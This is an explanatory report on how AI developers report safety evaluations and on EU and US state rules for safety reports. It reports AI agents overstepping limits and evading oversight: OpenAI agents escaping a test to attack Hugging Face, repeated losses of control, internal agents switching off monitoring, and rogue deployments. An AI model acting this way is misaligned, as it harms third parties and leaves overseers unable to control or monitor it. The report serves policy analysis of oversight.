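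For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can rarely compare a developer's score with anyone else's. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for sample size.

Neither kind of card solves the problem of unpublished tests. Ghosh and colleagues' software cannot read unreleased results, and they leave decisions made before a test to preregistration. A narrow test can also have a well-completed audit card. Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, Google's report on Gemini 1.5 had the highest average, at 1.44 out of 2. Yet Bowen and colleagues found that Google had published dangerous-capability results for that model only with its safeguards on.

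### METR's four-week assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an example of a report that states its scope. It assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very hard to shut down.

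METR's report opens with its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR then summarizes the redactions and says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This gives readers some idea of how much each redaction matters.

METR also assessed companies during a set, shared period instead of waiting for each to release a model. Companies choose when to launch a model and publish its system card, but a shared assessment period prevents them from waiting until their results would look better. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

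Results from a four-week window also go out of date quickly. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in this pilot. Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its private information, so readers who saw a list of four participants couldn't tell whether a fifth had dropped out after seeing its results. Companies could also redact or anonymise private information. METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so the reliability of the redaction summary depends on METR's judgement. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. But the companies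 had no right to approve the final report, which made METR more independent than under some earlier agreements.

### Objections to fuller reporting and fixed plans

Details of tests for dangerous capabilities can help attackers. STREAM therefore allows a developer to give sensitive details to an independent third party, which then vouches for them in the report. ISED suggests three levels of disclosure: one for the public, a fuller one for trusted bodies such as governments, and a detailed one for the developer. Most facts about scope, such as the number of test questions or the date of a test, are not dangerous to publish. The case for secrecy is stronger for the methods testers use to draw out a model's abilities, which may also be trade secrets. If those methods are withheld, readers have to rely on the third party's competence and independence.

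Models also change quickly, and a plan written for one may not suit the next. Vaccaro suggests plans with stages. For example, a researcher might register that if a model gets over 90% right in a trial run, the main test will use harder questions from a reserve set. Researchers may also depart from a plan if they say so and explain why. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and ask only for a provisional list of results that would raise the risk rating. These approaches seem sufficient for tests that a developer repeats with each model, but they work less well for unexpected dangers, which nobody can register in advance.

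A more serious problem is that developers can run the tests privately, see the results and then register a plan that fits them. Vaccaro's form requires a history of earlier trials and a statement that data collection has not begun. She concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier. This argument is stronger for a university experiment than for a company testing its own model. A drug trial has no results until patients enrol, but a developer may have tested early versions of its model for months and can know roughly how the final version will do without breaking any promise.

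A preregistered plan is much more credible when the developer cannot run the test itself, because the developer then has no earlier results to consult. SecureBio, for example, keeps some of its tasks private and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it shares. It gives companies only overall scores, so they cannot train for particular questions.

Long checklists may also go unread or unfilled. Under STREAM, a report on six benchmarks could have to cover more than 100 points, with up to 18 for each benchmark and five for the conclusions. STREAM says that a few sentences are enough for many criteria and that developers can state shared details once, and it provides a three-page template. Ghosh and colleagues are less hopeful about forms that people fill in by hand, which they say have not been widely adopted. Their software does the work automatically and gives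 non-specialists a plain-language summary. It saves readers time, but it can't supply facts that developers never published.

Lack of time is a problem for evaluators too. According to UK AISI, the French government's evaluation institute recommends that those with limited resources first work out which decision a test is meant to inform. The same principle could help shorten reports. A change in the model version or the safeguards can reverse a conclusion, so it is more important to report than how the graders were recruited.

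### Cotra's case for more evidence

Most of these proposals would make existing claims easier to check. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about that risk are too vague to verify and nobody has a settled way to measure it. She argues that it matters more for companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

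She gives three reasons. Companies could learn from one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately with competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid development, could join the debate on standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

Cotra's argument is strongest for dangers that nobody yet knows how to test, because a developer cannot register the result that would change its mind if it does not know which results matter. Tests for chemical and biological dangers are further along, so a reporting standard can already do some good there. But more evidence does not by itself prevent selection. A company that publishes ten more favourable results and withholds the bad ones gives readers more detail but still misleads them. Cotra's standard, which is to share as much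 as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion, would guard against this only if readers could also tell what was missing.

### Who has adopted the proposals

Independent evaluators have adopted some of these ideas. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and follows it in every assessment. SecureBio discloses which versions of a model it could test, when it could test them, and whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Developers may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to hide poor results.

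Governments have also begun to issue guidance. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published a best-practice document for AI evaluation. ISED expects templates for evaluation reports to become more common, and notes that the American institute CAISI has produced one. Evaluation Cards already exist as a public website, and their creators are working to add them to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models.

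It is less clear how far developers have changed their own reports. The four companies in METR's pilot accepted an outside assessment with a fixed window, but only with the right to withdraw. The three reports that Reed and colleagues graded came out before STREAM, so their scores cannot show whether any developer has since followed it.

Preregistration seems to have spread least. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) observe in *Reproducibility* that AI conferences and journals do not require it. NeurIPS, a leading conference, hosted small workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. In the records Ghosh and colleagues compiled, the field for a link to a registered plan was empty for every benchmark. Some researchers, such as Gringras and Huyut, do register their tests, but readers will almost never find a plan to compare with a published score.

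## What the EU code and US state laws require a safety report to cover

Developers can ignore a voluntary standard such as STREAM, but the European Union and several US states now make some safety reports compulsory.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) describes how to meet the duties that concern severe dangers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. Because the Act's duties are mandatory, a company that doesn't sign the code has to satisfy the European Commission in some other way.

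The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) became law in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, but complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, repeats much of SB 53 word for word. Illinois has since passed its own law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

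| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Developers with full duties | All makers of such models | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| What triggers a report | Release on the EU market | Release of a new or substantially modified model to third parties | As in California |
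| Internal use | Described in the report at release | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule |
| Updates | When the case for safety weakens materially, and generally every six months for a company's most capable models | With each substantially modified version | As in California |
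| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Redactions | Almost none in the regulator's copy; the public gets at most a summary | Trade secrets, security and public safety, with an explanation | As in California |
| Who can check | The EU's AI Office, which receives the full report | The state attorney general, who can sue | The attorney general, and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
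| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The state laws concern only "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress would not belong in such a report, however many people they covered.

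Developers below the revenue threshold only have to publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They don't have to publish any safety results.

### The four scope choices

The EU code has the most detailed rules on the system boundary. A developer must describe each version it plans to release and how their safeguards differ. It must also explain how testers drew out the model's abilities, and compare scores across versions and test settings. The state laws require only summaries of the developer's risk assessments and their results. Neither state has a specific rule requiring a company to disclose that it tested a model with its safeguards on.

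All three texts set a deadline for the first report, but none sets a cut-off date for the evidence in it. The EU code does require the developer to list foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. In California and New York, a report on an unchanged model can stand indefinitely.

On deployment, the EU report must describe how people have used the model and are expected to use it, including any part it played in building or testing other models. The state reports must list intended uses and general restrictions. Neither the EU code nor the state laws require companies to report a rate of harmful events or separate figures for chat and agent sessions, so the company in the first section's hypothetical example could leave out all three of its rates.

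The developer mostly chooses the subset of evaluations. Under both state laws, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it will assess catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and summarise the results when it releases a model. The framework is a little like a registered plan for a drug trial, but it can be much less specific. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore relax a threshold, release a model under the new one, and explain the change almost a month after making it.

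The EU code also lets the developer judge which tests are relevant, but the developer must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request. Raw answers can reveal errors that a score hides. In Gringras's experiment, for example, the software read the pronoun "I" as an answer letter.

Both states also prohibit "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. The ban could apply to a company that presented its best month as typical, but it doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith.

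### Four months of internal use, then a preview

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its engineers start using the model on 1 February 2027, and on 1 June the company sells access to a "preview" in Europe and the US.

From February to May, the company need not tell the public anything about the model. In California and New York, it must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. At least one summary is due during those four months on the standard schedule, but there might be none on a six-month schedule.

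The EU code requires some testing during development, and the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the computing threshold. However, the Act generally does not cover models that a company uses only for internal processes, so the full report is not due until release.

Suppose that in March an agent running on the model breaks out of a test and copies another company's data, but nobody is hurt and the damage is small. Neither state would normally require a report. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company is the first to judge whether this exception applies. The EU code requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, though it is less clear whether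 this applies to a model not yet on the market.

Customers can use the model on 1 June, so both states' laws require the company to publish a report by that day, even if the release is called a "preview". The company must also give the AI Office its full report, or an interim one if the Office accepts a delay of up to 15 business days. The AI Office will learn how the company used the model internally during those four months, but the American public may not, because the state laws don't require the published report to cover that period.

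The answer would change if the company gave the preview only to 20 outside specialists so they could look for faults. Both state laws exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. Google could hardly have used this exclusion for its Gemini 2.5 Pro preview, which it offered widely to students. A free trial for a few thousand volunteers would be harder to judge.

### The complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers

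In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In May, OpenAI had published the framework the law requires, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra with system cards that mentioned none of these tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

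OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber danger. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit the regulations.

This answer is reasonable for cyber offence, where readers got a rating under another name. It is much weaker for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI seems to have broken its own framework if it never assigned the tiers. If it assigned them privately, the law probably still required it to publish a summary.

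Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million in California. In New York, the same three could cost up to $7 million if they occurred after the RAISE Act takes effect.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

A more serious case showed how narrowly SB 53 defines an incident. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test, attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, for two and a half days, and got into five customer datasets. The state concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have accepted his earlier, broader bill.

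OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed. Fifteen states also demanded more information about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

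On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

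OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is at most a third. The other incidents may have been milder, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how OpenAI chose the 27. They also can't compare the 80 with Anthropic's four, because Anthropic counted only cases above a certain severity and the reports of OpenAI's figure don't give the number of test runs.

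OpenAI said in a statement to Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. It also said it had dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

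The possible fine depends on what counts as one violation. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If a court instead counted each user reached by a misleading statement, the total could be billions of dollars.

Boone also reports an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This resembles the deception that SB 53 covers, but OpenAI would have to report it to the state only if the agents had deceived the company and the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

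### What is in force in December 2026

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act was due to start 90 days after it became law, but the amendments delayed it until 1 January 2027, so New York cannot yet enforce it. The EU's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and under the AI Act's timetable the Commission could begin fining companies in August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

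New York's amendments also narrowed the law. It now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final version omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. A report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company can comply by stating that it used none.

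Congress could replace the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, introduced in the House that September, would impose a similar temporary ban. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from the same month, would instead make developers put advanced models through a federal testing programme before release. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

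Federal agencies might also try to override the states. In December 2025, Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into doing so (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

The RAISE Act allows a milder form of replacement. If federal incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as New York's, the state can let developers follow those instead, as long as they send it copies of their incident reports. Developers would still have to publish a safety report.

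### The case for loose wording

Lawmakers have good reason not to prescribe particular tests. If a 2025 law had required Anthropic's older prompt injection benchmark, companies would already be stuck with a test that can barely tell recent models apart. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and twelve colleagues (2026) write that making rules too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and has the government check it. Ziosi and colleagues see this as a way to learn what later laws should require. Some of them have since joined AI companies or the California office that receives incident reports.

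Trade secrets also justify some flexibility. The state laws handle this fairly well, since a developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of full reports, but a small company can build a dangerous model. The California Legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 and said that further legislation might be needed. The computing threshold has a similar weakness, because a company that finds a more efficient way to train can build a highly capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

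### The case against it

*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to [companies] to choose what the rules are". This gives companies an incentive to promise little. OpenAI faced a complaint about missing tiers because it had promised them. A company that had promised only to "assess serious risks appropriately" would have given its critics much less to check.

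New York requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company handles each listed subject, including how it sets danger thresholds. California also requires a description, but its law doesn't include the words "in detail". Ziosi and her colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework should be.

Vague rules can also be bad for companies because a developer cannot be sure whether it has complied, as Hochul's complaint about the original RAISE Act suggests. The arguments for flexibility apply much more to which tests a developer runs than to what it reports about them. Stating whether the safeguards were on during a test reveals no trade secret, costs a small firm almost nothing, and will still make sense when the test is obsolete.

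New York could require such facts without passing another law. The RAISE Act allows the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to write detailed rules and to consider additional reporting and publication requirements.
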